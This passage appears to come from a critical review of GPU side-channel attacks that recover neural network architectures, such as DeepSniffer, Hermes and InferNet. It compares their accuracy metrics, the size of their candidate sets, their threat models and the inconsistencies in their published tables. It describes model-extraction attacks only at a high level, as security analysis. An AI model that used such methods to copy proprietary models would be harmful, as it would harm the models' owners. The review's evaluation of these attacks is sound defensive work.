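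By that standard, InferNet's tests on two GPUs are good evidence only for those two. Anwar and colleagues make a broader claim, that their signal is "hardware-agnostic" within a GPU generation. But the classifier that was perfect on matching hardware identified fewer than half of the networks correctly when the GPU changed.

Fayolle and colleagues also warn that researchers define errors differently. Suppose a network's layers are convolution, normalization, ReLU, convolution, ReLU, and an attack misses only the normalization. If the researcher counts the edits needed to correct the sequence, the error rate is 20%, because inserting one layer is enough. But if the researcher compares the two sequences position by position, every layer after the first is wrong, and the error rate is 80%.

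Published attacks on GPUs measure accuracy in different ways, so ranking DeepSniffer, ModelSpy and InferNet by their reported numbers would be meaningless. DeepSniffer counts the corrections needed to fix a predicted sequence. ModelSpy's 97.6% is the share of moments it labeled correctly, and InferNet's 100% is the share of networks it named correctly.

The size of a candidate set can also be misleading. Anwar and colleagues emphasize that their set of 90 networks is more than four times larger than those in earlier attacks, which had at most 20. But identifying a network from the larger set takes only about 2.2 more bits of information.

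In five of InferNet's published results, the classifier's top five guesses include the right network name less often than its first guess is right. This is impossible if both figures come from the same predictions, because a correct first guess is also among the top five. One of these results is the 74.6% behind the reported accuracy across GPUs. The differences are at most 1.3 percentage points, so they hardly affect the conclusions, but they suggest a mistake in the calculation or the tables.

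The right measure also depends on the attacker's goal. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish accuracy (how often a copy is right), fidelity (how often it agrees with the original, including on mistakes) and transferability (how often inputs that fool the copy also fool the original). Hermes showed that its copies were as accurate as the originals, while DeepSniffer tested a form of transferability. Fidelity would be a better test of whether the attacker has the same model.

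### How later papers describe earlier ones

Researchers sometimes cite an experiment without mentioning its limits. Horváth and colleagues list DeepSniffer in a table of 27 studies of physical side channels, as one of only six on GPUs. Its measurements came from performance counters, so the table overstates how much published work had physically measured GPUs. Anwar and colleagues describe DeepSniffer as analyzing memory traffic "from bus snooping", without mentioning that the researchers emulated the snooping.

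Wang and colleagues write that PCIe snooping can capture GPU activity with about 98% accuracy "in practice", and that a spy program can observe the victim's cache with about 90% accuracy. They cite *Rendered Insecure*, among other work, for the idea of a spy on a shared GPU. That paper's neural-network experiment reached a precision of 88.6%, but it was guessing the width of an input layer, not measuring cache traffic, so the result is little evidence of how accurately a spy can observe the cache.

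In the original Hermes attack, Zhu and colleagues looked up kernels in a database and read the victim's weights directly from the packets. Jain and colleagues instead describe Hermes as training models to reconstruct the architecture and weights. A defense designed to confuse a trained model would not stop an attacker who can read the data directly.

The most common criticism of earlier attacks is that they are impractical in the cloud. Anwar and colleagues write that Hermes, DeepSniffer and similar attacks are infeasible in typical cloud services because they rely on hardware access or physical proximity. This is true when the attacker is just another customer, but not when the attacker is the cloud operator, who can open the hardware and whom confidential computing is meant to keep out.

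The criticism also applies to InferNet. InferNet needs less equipment than Hermes, but neither attack works for someone who only sends requests to a hosted model. Both are more realistic when a company gives customers a copy of its model to run themselves.
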